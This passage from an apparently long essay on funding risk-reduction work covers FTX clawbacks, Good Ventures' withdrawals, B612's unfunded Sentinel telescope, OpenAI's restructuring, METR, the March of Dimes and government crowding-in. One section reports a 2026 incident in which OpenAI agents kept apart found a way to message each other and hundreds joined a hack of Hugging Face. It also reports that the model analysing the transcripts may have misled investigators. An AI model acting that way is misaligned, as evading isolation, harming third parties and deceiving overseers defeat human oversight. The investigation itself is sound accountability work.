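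Some grantees had hired people or signed leases expecting money that never came. Others had to worry that they might need to return money they had already spent. Under American law, the managers of a bankrupt company can often recover, or "claw back", gifts that it made while insolvent in the two years before it filed, because that money should have gone to its creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in Britain and the United States, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million.

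The loss of FTX's money also affected groups that had never received any of it. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited affected grantees to apply for help, but it also paused most new commitments in this area for about a month while it worked out how to share less money among more applicants. Its own main donors also lost wealth in 2022, because Dustin Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook, whose parent company's share price fell by almost two-thirds. Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to recommended global health charities from $500 million to $350 million. Having two large donors helped less than it might have, because cryptocurrencies and technology shares fell in the same year.

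Toma's report gives some sense of how solid Bankman-Fried's fortune looked five months before it was gone. In June 2022 she cited him with approval as a donor who understood political power, and urged people who cared about nuclear weapons to learn from that kind of giving.

### Good Ventures drops some causes

Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had plenty of money when it withdrew from several causes in 2024. Open Philanthropy announced the withdrawal that June. The causes made up less than 5% of the foundation's yearly grantmaking and included the welfare of wild animals and insects and the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Moskovitz said that controversial grants could damage the reputation of his other work, and that defending them took time and energy.

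A 5% change for a donor can be a 50% change for a grantee, and these were small fields with few other funders. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, had to look for new large donors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong and had also received money from FTX, asked its readers and other supporters for $3 million at the end of 2024 and raised roughly $2 million. It survived, but it could appeal directly to a large audience, which a laboratory studying insects cannot do.

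This kind of withdrawal is a particular problem for work on existential risk, because groups that criticise a government or a powerful company are often controversial. A donor can stop funding them while still believing their work is useful.

### Different reasons for stopping

These cases look similar from a grantee's point of view, but they call for different protection.

| Why the money stops | Example | Are other donors likely to stop too? | What would help the grantee most |
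|---|---|---|---|
| The donor changes strategy | MacArthur and nuclear security | Usually not | Long notice, or savings of its own |
| The donor's fortune falls | FTX | Yes, if they hold similar assets | Donors whose wealth comes from different industries |
| The donor fears for its reputation | Good Ventures in 2024 | Yes, if the cause has become unpopular | Donors with different politics, or many small ones |
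| The donor dies or reaches a planned end date | Warren Buffett and the Gates Foundation | No | Finding a successor well before the date |

Buffett, who had given the Gates Foundation tens of billions of dollars, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that his gifts to it would stop when he died. The foundation plans to close in 2045. End dates are also common in funding for work on technological risk. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, and it had earlier run a time-limited nuclear programme. Toma notes that MacArthur was not the first nuclear funder to leave, and links to an evaluation of Hewlett's programme.

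A known end date is, in principle, the easiest of these to plan for. It can still cause trouble if the danger outlasts the funding. Five years may be long enough to write a safety standard for laboratories, but people will need to update it for as long as the laboratories exist.

### Remedies

Groups are usually advised to have several donors, which makes a sudden collapse in funding less likely and gives them time to recruit new donors. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. A group with one donor then has a 10% chance of losing all its funding next year, while a group with five equal donors has less than a 1% chance of losing more than half. Both groups still lose an average of 10% a year, so unless they find new donors, each can expect to have about 35% of its original funding after ten years. Having several donors protects a group less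 if they all own the same kind of shares, as many donors with AI company stock do.

Pooling money can also help. The members of the nuclear consortium argue that together they can make larger grants than any of them could alone, which Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes as the answer to a long-standing problem in the field. But the members keep full control over their own grant decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, and each signs its own agreement with the grantee. Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund gave away about $1.7 million in 2025, and only about $40,000 of that went through the consortium.

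Carnegie also dominates the pool. It supplied 55% of the first round, and more than half the money for each of the eight projects it joined, according to a comparison of its own grants with the consortium's list. If Carnegie left, each of those eight would lose more than half its funding, although seven of them officially have several funders. The consortium has made donors easier to find, since one application now reaches all of them, and in January 2026 it attracted a new Swedish member, the Global Challenges Foundation, but it has done less to spread the risk of one donor leaving.

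Multi-year grants give a group time to plan. Tierney valued not having to reapply to MacArthur every year, and Chang and colleagues report that one organisation used the foundation's multi-year support to win matching money from an individual donor. The final programme's results are consistent with this, since nearly half of the ten essential organisations found some new money during those years. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have found it without the extra time. FTX shows that a donor who promises three years of funding may be unable to pay in the third, and that even money already received can be clawed back.

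An endowment, a fund that a group invests so it can live on the returns, is the best protection against a donor's change of mind, provided the grantee owns it. MacArthur's own endowment, worth billions of dollars, kept the foundation going but did not keep it in the nuclear field. One grantee proposed putting its last MacArthur grant into an endowment that would permanently fund a nuclear policy fellowship.

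Endowments are expensive to set up. If an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, replacing MacArthur's $15 million a year would take $375 million. The $30 million for the foundation's final programme, if endowed, would have produced only $1.2 million a year. MacArthur gave more than $375 million over four decades, but to fund an endowment it would have had to give most of that at the start, before anyone knew which groups would do good work. Endowments also suit AI safety poorly if the next few years matter most, since 96% of the money would stay invested during the first year. They make more sense for reducing nuclear risk or watching the sky for asteroids, where the work will probably be much the same in 2060.

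Ordinary savings are a cheaper compromise that can cover a group's shortfalls for a time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large American non-profit, spent $19.5 million in 2022 and took in $14 million, according to its tax filing. Its net assets of $79 million could cover a shortfall that size for about 14 years if it was free to spend them all. Most groups have far smaller savings, partly because donors prefer to pay for projects.

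Small donors are less likely to all withdraw at once. Ploughshares was founded in 1981 and still asks the public for year-end gifts (Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026)). It has outlasted MacArthur's nuclear programme. But Ploughshares also takes money from foundations, and its survival does not show that small gifts could pay for the whole field.

### Governments cut budgets too

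Public money is sometimes no steadier than philanthropy. In early 2025 the Trump administration reviewed the programmes of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and cancelled about 83% of them within roughly six weeks. Some had helped poorer countries to detect outbreaks of disease. Project Impact, the American disaster preparedness programme, also ended abruptly. MacArthur's grantees, by contrast, had nearly three years to prepare for the end of their funding.

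Other public budgets are much more stable. The British government plans to cut its AI Security Institute's budget by only 9%, and has set out that budget until 2030. Private nuclear funding fell by about 33% between 2019 and 2020. These are only two examples, and they differ in more than who pays, but they fit how governments and foundations make funding decisions. Governments usually spread cuts across many agencies and rarely close one entirely, while a foundation can easily reduce its funding from $15 million to nothing.

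A government's cuts also usually need approval from more people than a foundation's do. For 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American basic research, by more than half, but Congress cut it by a few per cent. Nobody outside MacArthur could reverse its board's decision.

When a large public cut goes through, donors can replace very little of it. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American foundation that gives away $11 million a year, found $800,000 for eleven scientists who had lost federal grants or were waiting for delayed ones, according to Physics Today (2026). That is about $73,000 each. The Simons Foundation and its international partner are among the largest private funders of mathematics and physics, but together they budget only around $100 million a year for those subjects,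 which the National Science Foundation spends in about four days.

The American government could easily afford to replace MacArthur's $15 million a year, which is a tiny fraction of its defence budget. But a government that wants to build more nuclear weapons has little reason to pay for independent experts who argue against them, so those experts may have to depend on private donors, however unreliable they are.

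## New private organisations that tried to do the work themselves

Existing donors are few and can leave, but people who worry about a danger can also found their own organisation and raise money for it. Premise 3 of the case for private action is that this works. The Lifeboat Foundation was a poor test of this premise, because it had little money and vague plans. The B612 Foundation, OpenAI and METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) all had founders whom experts took seriously and a specific idea of what to build or study.

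### A telescope that donors did not buy

The B612 Foundation wants to find dangerous asteroids before they hit Earth. Its work doesn't address dangerous technologies, because asteroids are a natural risk, but its telescope project is still a clean test of fundraising. The telescope had a price, a design and a company ready to build it, and it couldn't easily make the danger worse.

In 2012 the foundation announced Sentinel, a space telescope with an estimated cost of $450 million. The foundation's chief executive, Ed Lu, and its chair emeritus, Rusty Schweickart, were both former astronauts. Sentinel would detect asteroids by their heat, and its mission director expected it to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, as well as many smaller ones. Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch* reports that by August 2014 astronomers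 had found only 565 near-Earth asteroids about 50 metres wide, out of perhaps 520,000. An asteroid no larger than that damaged trees across 2,000 square kilometres of Siberia in 1908.

According to SpaceNews, the foundation compared its task to raising money for a museum or a university building. It aimed to raise $30 million to $40 million a year but took in about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. At the 2013 rate, paying for Sentinel would have taken about 280 years. Even at $40 million a year, it would have taken more than eleven years. The planned launch date was December 2016, so the foundation was presumably hoping for a few very large gifts.

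The foundation was also saving hardly any of the money for the telescope. In 2013 it spent more than $1.5 million, including salaries for two employees and fees for consultants, and ended the year with less than $1 million in assets.

The foundation even had some free publicity, more vivid than most causes get. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, breaking thousands of windows and injuring more than a thousand people. The foundation's revenue rose by about $400,000 that year, though some of that increase might have come without the explosion.

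### What NASA expected from Sentinel

NASA signed an agreement with B612 in 2012. No money changed hands. NASA would give technical advice and, after the launch, let the foundation use the antennas with which it talks to distant spacecraft. In return, B612 would send its observations to the Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid data. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft* lists four milestones:

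- start of the contract with the manufacturer, Ball Aerospace, in November 2012
- a preliminary design review in October 2013
- a critical design review, the last big check before construction, in October 2014
- launch in December 2016

B612 missed all three that came due while the agreement lasted.

NASA had its own reason to want Sentinel to work, since it was going to miss Congress's target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. When members of Congress pressed NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, about asteroid detection in 2013, he said he didn't want anybody to think that B612 would save the planet, "but they are doing what we need to do". He was pointing the legislature that sets NASA's budget to a privately funded telescope that then had less than 1% of its funding.

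By January 2015 NASA had told an advisory panel that it was re-examining its "reliance on the private sector" for a space-based survey. It ended its agreement with B612 that August, because B612 had not started developing the telescope and NASA could no longer afford to reserve funds to support it. NASA estimated that it had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on the agreement. B612 said that its timeline had always depended on fundraising and that it would carry on.

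The more serious possible harm was a delay to NEOCam, a similar public telescope proposed by a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Some scientists feared that Sentinel would spoil NEOCam's chances. In a *Nature* article reprinted by Scientific American, the planetary scientist Timothy Swindle said that if Sentinel couldn't fly, it was "just a distraction from getting a job done that needs to get done".

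Some evidence supports this fear. In 2015 NASA had no plans for a dedicated asteroid-hunting spacecraft, and it made NEOCam one of five finalists in a competition for new missions seven weeks after it dropped Sentinel. But NASA had passed over NEOCam in 2006 and 2010, before Sentinel existed, and did so again in 2017, when it no longer supported Sentinel. The competition was for science missions, which put a telescope meant for protection at a disadvantage. Sentinel probably delayed the public telescope by three years at most, and perhaps not at all.

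NASA eventually took up the NEOCam design outside the competition and renamed it NEO Surveyor. Dreier (2022), in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed*, says that getting the telescope into full development took more than 15 years, with lobbying by the Planetary Society, a membership organisation of space enthusiasts. Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected* reports that the estimated cost had by then risen from up to $600 million to $1.2 billion, and that the launch had moved from 2026 to June 2028.

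The project has since made up a little of its delay. The spacecraft could launch as early as September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026), and in October NASA (2026) released a photograph of a technician inspecting its six-metre sunshade. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reports that astronomers have still found fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres.

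Sentinel lacked money, not engineering skill. Ball Aerospace, which was to build it, is now part of BAE Systems and is working on NASA's NEO Surveyor. NEO Surveyor's cost doubled, but the project survived, and NASA could spread the increase over several years of its budget. A similar increase would have been very hard on Sentinel, because B612 would have had to raise another $450 million from donors who had not given the first $450 million.

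Sentinel never flew, but B612 is doing better without it. The foundation had revenue of $5.59 million in 2024 and spent $4.26 million, according to ProPublica's *B612 Foundation*. It now works largely on software, including a program that searches for asteroids in existing telescope images. In 2022 it announced that the program had found more than 100 new asteroids. A few million dollars a year is enough for this kind of work, mainly because others paid for the telescopes.

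### OpenAI outgrows its donors

OpenAI's founders hoped to protect the world from dangerous AI by building advanced AI themselves, in a non-profit with no shareholders. When they announced it in December 2015, they said that backers including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion. According to OpenAI, donors gave about $130.5 million, or 13% of the amount announced. Musk gave $38 million of this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

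The $1 billion figure was partly for show. According to emails OpenAI later published, two of the other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much bigger number so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. The fundraising met the original $100 million goal and brought in more than 45 times what B612 raised in 2012 and 2013.

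But by 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing. AI systems were improving as developers trained them with more computing power, and Google could buy as much as it liked. Musk agreed about the scale. At the end of 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote to the others: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI's lawyers reportedly made the same argument in court in 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*).

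OpenAI's leaders were probably right about this, although they had an interest in saying it, because some of them stood to become very rich if OpenAI turned into a company. Donors gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025, counting every funder on Manifund's list, and that would not cover one year of the spending OpenAI had in mind in 2017. But the leaders assumed that OpenAI had to compete with the largest companies in the world. A non-profit that only studied how to make AI safe would have needed much less.

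OpenAI changed its structure in several steps:

- In March 2019 it created a company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so somebody who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times as much as all the donors had given.
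- In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board had kept its legal control, but it could not use it against people who were able to take their work to Microsoft.
- In December 2024 the leadership proposed a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. It backed down in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.
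- In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The caps on profit disappeared. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board and received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time.

The donors' $130.5 million had thus become a fortune about a thousand times as large, and the foundation has begun to make grants from it. That is an astonishing return for charity, but the case is much less encouraging as a test of premise 3, because the founders thought the work required an organisation with no need to make money, and donors could pay for one for only about three years.

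Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, saying it had broken its founding commitment to benefit humanity rather than make private profits. According to Business Today's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit, says court never ruled on core allegations*, he sought up to $150 billion in damages and asked the court to undo the restructuring. OpenAI replied that nobody had made a binding agreement to keep it purely non-profit. It could also point out that Musk now owned a competing AI company.

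In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. California allows three years for such a claim, and the jurors thought he had known about the company's commercial plans for longer than that. The judge immediately accepted the advisory jury's finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

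Musk warned that the ruling would create "a precedent to loot charities". This seems exaggerated, since the court never decided whether OpenAI had wronged its donors. But the case does show how little protection a donor has. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and could afford any lawyer, and he still missed the deadline. Someone who gave $500 in 2016 would have had little hope of holding OpenAI to its original plan.

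### METR stays small

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are likely to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In its best-known study, researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then checked which of those tasks AI agents could finish. The length of the tasks agents could complete, measured by the time people needed, had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR also developed an early version of a policy requiring a company to add safeguards as its models reach certain levels of ability. Many AI developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

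This work costs very little compared with a space telescope or a leading AI model. METR received $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from contributions, and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Sentinel's $450 million would have covered about 55 years of spending at that rate. METR ended 2024 with $5.4 million in savings, enough for about eight months.

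METR is also less dependent on one donor than much of the field. The donors it names include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, older foundations such as Pew and Packard, Schmidt Sciences, Longview's pooled funds and several technology founders. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is not among them. METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, which matches donors with ambitious charities. METR also receives public money through support from Britain's AI Security Institute and payments from the European Union's AI Office for technical advice.

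METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. Its rule used to be looser. In an undated fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, said that it would take gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule turns away people who understand the subject and can afford to give. It may also slow METR's growth. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring while AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay to the same researchers.

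METR does accept free use of the companies' models. In one six-day investigation at OpenAI, its researchers and a colleague used about $400,000 of free computing, about 5% of what METR spent in 2024. Without free use, METR could still test models, but it would have to raise more money or do less.

### Six days at OpenAI

After Hugging Face was hacked in July 2026, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to work out what its agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that hundreds of them had worked together on the attack.

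Outsiders had rarely, if ever, examined an AI company's failure so closely. The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. But OpenAI set the period under investigation, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and anything after July 13. The agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added, did not cover the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and they reported that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

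METR had its own view of what an investigation like this requires, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. OpenAI provided only some of it:

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents. |
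| Complete transcripts | They had about 1,300. Most had small gaps, but together they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. |
| Interviews with staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | The agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. |

The investigation was originally planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they substantially revised their report each time. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. If OpenAI had stopped after the second visit, the report would have been worse, and METR could have done nothing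 about it.

The investigators also could not read that many transcripts themselves in six days, because many run to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found several errors in its analysis and say they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them.

They nonetheless called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Both views are reasonable, because the investigation revealed much that the public would otherwise have had to rely on OpenAI for, but it did so under terms that an air crash investigator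 would not have accepted.

### Why polio was different

The campaign against polio is the best precedent for premise 3. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to an illness diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. People soon called it the March of Dimes, after a radio appeal that led listeners to post more than two and a half million dimes (ten-cent coins) to the White House.

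The March of Dimes, a private organisation, raised a large sum from ordinary people to fight polio. In 1954 it organised and paid for the trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which involved about 1.8 million schoolchildren. It also committed $9 million to buy vaccine before anyone knew the result, so that manufacturers would start production. The trial succeeded, and the US government licensed the vaccine in April 1955, on the day researchers announced the results.

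| | What it had to pay for | How visible the danger was | Whose cooperation it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B612's Sentinel | $450 million before it could find a single asteroid | Low, apart from one explosion over Russia | Little, apart from NASA's antennas |
| OpenAI as a non-profit | Billions of dollars a year, by its leaders' estimate | Low in 2015 | Little |
| METR | $8.2 million in 2024 | Low for the public, high for a few donors | AI companies, for most of its tests |
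| March of Dimes | A huge trial, after years of research and patient care | Very high | Parents, schools and doctors, who were mostly eager to help |

Sentinel's $450 million cost was a problem, and so was the need to raise all of it before the telescope could find any asteroids. METR could still test some models with half as much money. The March of Dimes could spend each year's gifts on leg braces and hospital care while scientists worked on a vaccine, so donors saw results long before 1954.

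This also makes it harder to raise the first few million. Someone considering a $1 million gift to Sentinel in 2014 could see that B612 had less than that in the bank and reasonably conclude that the telescope would never fly and the gift would be wasted. Donors in List and Lucking-Reiley's experiment favoured campaigns that already had most of their money, and Sentinel never got near a tenth of its target. A promise to refund donors if the campaign failed would have removed the fear of waste, but the campaign would still have needed donors to give the $450 million.

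OpenAI had a different problem, because it had no fixed sum to raise. A telescope costs about the same whether or not anyone else builds one, but the cost of staying among the leading AI developers rises whenever a competitor spends more, and competitors can raise money from investors. Any charity that tries to make a technology safe by building it first will face this problem, unless the technology is cheap.

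Visibility matters most when a project needs the public's money. The March of Dimes could show people a child in leg braces, and about 58,000 Americans caught polio in 1952, which meant that many people knew a victim. METR has no victims to show, but it can manage without them because a few dozen well-informed donors are enough to fund it. Sentinel cost too much for a few enthusiasts of ordinary wealth, and the danger it addressed seemed too remote to everyone else. No billionaire paid for it, although one could have done so alone.

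METR's main weakness is that it needs permission from AI companies, and money does little to fix this. Parents had good reason to let their children join the polio vaccine trial because they wanted them to have the vaccine, while an AI company may lose money if a test delays its product. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and test without permission.

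## Private money that brings governments in, and what only governments can do

B612 could not raise the money for its telescope, and METR can test most leading AI models only if their developers agree. A government could solve both problems, since it can pay for spacecraft and require companies to allow testing. A donor may therefore do more good by getting a government to act than by paying for the work directly. Economists call it crowding in when one funder's spending leads another to spend more. The best-known examples come from nuclear security and vaccines.

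### A study that reached the Senate in time

When the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, it had about 27,000 nuclear weapons, and nobody knew who would end up controlling them. That December the United States passed a law to help secure and destroy them. People call it Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Democratic senator Sam Nunn and Republican senator Richard Lugar.

Foundations had paid for much of the research behind it. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years. Researchers at Brookings, Harvard and Stanford used this and money from the Carnegie Corporation to work out how the two superpowers could secure their weapons together. The historian Benjamin Soskis collected accounts of what happened next, and Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, gives roughly this sequence:

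- On November 13, 1991, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdrew a proposal that combined help with the weapons and humanitarian aid. Many in Congress disliked foreign aid, and the White House gave little support.
- On November 19, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter to brief Nunn and Lugar on his team's new study of the Soviet arsenal. Senate staff started drafting a bill with Carter that day.
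- On November 21, Carter repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast.
- Within about a week, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend $500 million of its budget on the weapons.
- On December 12, President George H. W. Bush signed the law.

By the end of 2009, the programme had dismantled 7,514 warheads and 768 long-range missiles.

Carnegie Corporation (2012) claims that the Harvard study "in turn led to" the law, and the MacArthur Foundation credits its grantees with many of the ideas behind it. Several senators who had opposed the first proposal supported the second a few days after hearing Carter, which is some evidence for these claims. But by then Lugar's support had also made the bill bipartisan, and the sponsors had narrowed it to focus on weapons. Soviet officials had also come to Washington that autumn, and a deputy minister of atomic energy had asked senators directly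 for help.

Nunn also knew about the danger without a foundation's help. He had met Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow after the failed coup that August, and his staff were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law anyway, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered a lot because the Soviet Union ceased to exist two weeks after Bush signed the law.

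The foundations could help quickly because they had started early. Carnegie launched a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and for years it had paid for meetings where Carter and his colleagues got to know both senators. It also paid for the senators and experts to visit Russia and Ukraine in March 1992, after which Congress broadened the government programme to cover things like housing for former Soviet missile officers. Two of the experts, Carter and William Perry, later helped run the government programme from the Pentagon.

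Studies and meetings are also a form of influence that American law allows foundations to fund. A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a heavy tax on the money, but it can fund non-partisan research and let legislators draw their own conclusions.

### Five million dollars for a clean-up in Serbia

In 2001 the Vinca nuclear institute, near Belgrade, had about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for two and a half bombs according to the American government. The institute had few guards, and in the 1990s its director had let badly paid staff clock in and then leave for second jobs. *Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003) reconstructs from interviews how the uranium was removed.

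The institute also had a pool of old reactor fuel that worried its scientists more than the uranium did. Yugoslav officials would not give up the uranium unless somebody helped with the pool. American diplomats believed they couldn't pay for this, because their money was for material that people could make into weapons, and the old fuel was mostly an environmental problem.

In July 2001 Debra Cagan, a State Department official, asked the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) for $5 million and wanted an answer within a week. Nunn, by then retired from the Senate, had founded NTI that January with the media owner Ted Turner. Turner first asked why the government couldn't pay. Nunn explained, and NTI agreed to provide the money.

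The following February, American negotiators went to Belgrade and offered $700,000 for the uranium. They had instructions not to discuss NTI's money, and after two days they left without an agreement. A few days later Laura Holgate of NTI flew in, and the two sides soon agreed to a deal in principle. On August 22, 2002, an aircraft took the uranium to Russia to be diluted into ordinary reactor fuel. NTI (2002) announced its contribution the next day.

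Accounts of who paid for what differ. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the removal would cost $3 million and that NTI would cover most of it, which is probably wrong because NTI's money was for cleaning up what stayed behind. The payments that Bleek lists for the uranium, the flight and the processing in Russia add up to about $2.5 million, all from the American government. That total falls between the $2 million in the Arms Control Association's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* and the nearly $3 million that UPI (2002) reported. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, promised about $2 million more for the clean-up.

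At first, governments and the IAEA put in about 90 cents for each dollar from NTI, but the clean-up turned out to cost far more. In 2008 the European Commission agreed to give $8.63 million, and Scoop's *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead* (2008) reported that the project still needed $25 million. If public bodies paid all of the remainder, they spent $7.60 for each dollar from NTI. The last of the old fuel left Serbia in 2010.

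Officials who worked on the project later disagreed about whether the government had needed NTI. The State Department had a fund it could spend regardless of other laws, so it could probably have paid for the clean-up. But the fund was small, and officials didn't want other countries to expect the same. One of them told Bleek that the government could certainly have done it alone, but probably not in time. NTI's $5 million therefore helped the work happen sooner, as Carnegie's money had in 1991.

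It may also have hidden a problem. NTI wanted Congress to give officials clearer powers to make such deals. But at a meeting with congressional staff in autumn 2002, Holgate was amazed to hear senior officials say they already had all the authority and money they needed, a claim that would have been much harder to make if the uranium had still been in Belgrade.

### Warren Buffett's conditional $50 million

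Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, and a factory that can make this fuel can also make material for bombs. A country that fears its suppliers will cut it off has a reason, or an excuse, to build such a factory. An international fuel bank weakens that excuse by keeping a reserve the country could buy from.

In September 2006 NTI offered the IAEA $50 million from Warren Buffett to start a bank. The offer had two conditions. The IAEA had to approve the bank, and governments had to add $100 million in money or uranium within two years. They missed the deadline and NTI extended it. A pledge from Kuwait finally took them past the target in March 2009:

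| Government | Approximate pledge |
|---|---|
| United States | $50M |
| European Union | $32M |
| Kuwait | $10M |
| United Arab Emirates | $10M |
| Norway | $5M |
| **Total** | **$107M** |

The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019, thirteen years after the offer.

This is better evidence of crowding in than an ordinary joint project, because governments would lose Buffett's $50 million if they didn't pay. The last $10 million was worth much more to the project than its face value, since it released all of Buffett's money. But extending the deadline weakened the threat a little, because governments could then guess that NTI would extend it again.

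Governments had also shown that they would pay for fuel reserves without a private donor. The United States announced one in 2005, and Russia filled one at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2010. An international bank lets countries buy fuel without depending on the United States or Russia. But some developing countries suspected that its purpose was to discourage them from making their own fuel, and it is hard to name a country that gave up plans for enrichment because of the bank.

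### A vaccine fund that governments helped to start

CEPI, the coalition that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases, began in 2017 with about $460 million. The Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, promised $100 million each, and Germany, Japan and Norway provided the rest. Governments gave only about $1.30 for every private dollar.

It is hard to say who brought in whom. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 had killed more than 11,000 people while promising vaccines remained unfinished, so governments already had a strong reason to pay. Norway was one of the founders, and its officials could reasonably say that they had brought in Gates.

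The two charities took the lead more clearly in CEPI's next big fundraising round. Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* reports that they were the first to announce pledges, together promising $300 million in January 2022. Britain and Japan followed with $511 million. CEPI had wanted $3.5 billion but ended the round with about $1.5 billion, including money left over from its COVID-19 work. Governments left this shortfall even though COVID-19 had already killed millions of people. If everything except the charities' $300 million was public, the ratio of public to charitable money was about 4 to 1.

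CEPI's latest funding round has started slowly. It wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that it already had $1.1 billion from early pledges and money left over from earlier gifts by donors such as Gates and Wellcome. In February 2026 CEPI asked governments, philanthropies and other partners for the remaining $2.5 billion. The European Commission promised up to €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, according to WAM's *European Commission commits €74 million for international coalition to strengthen global health* (2026). In September, Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged $240 million, less than a tenth of the request. Norway's $106 million and Britain's $134 million account for the whole sum, so Ethiopia's pledge must be very small or not included. Britain's pledge of up to £100 million is down from £160 million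 in 2022.

If governments eventually provide the full $2.5 billion, and we generously count all of the first $1.1 billion as private, governments will have given about $2.30 for every private dollar. CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics could cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. Its whole plan would cost about $720 million a year, or 0.1% of that.

### What the ratios leave out

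Donors like to quote ratios like these because they make a small gift look enormous:

| Case | Private money | Public money | Public dollars per private dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar | $5M (MacArthur's Brookings grant) | $500M (first authorisation) | 100 |
| Vinca, first deal | $5M | $4.5M | 0.9 |
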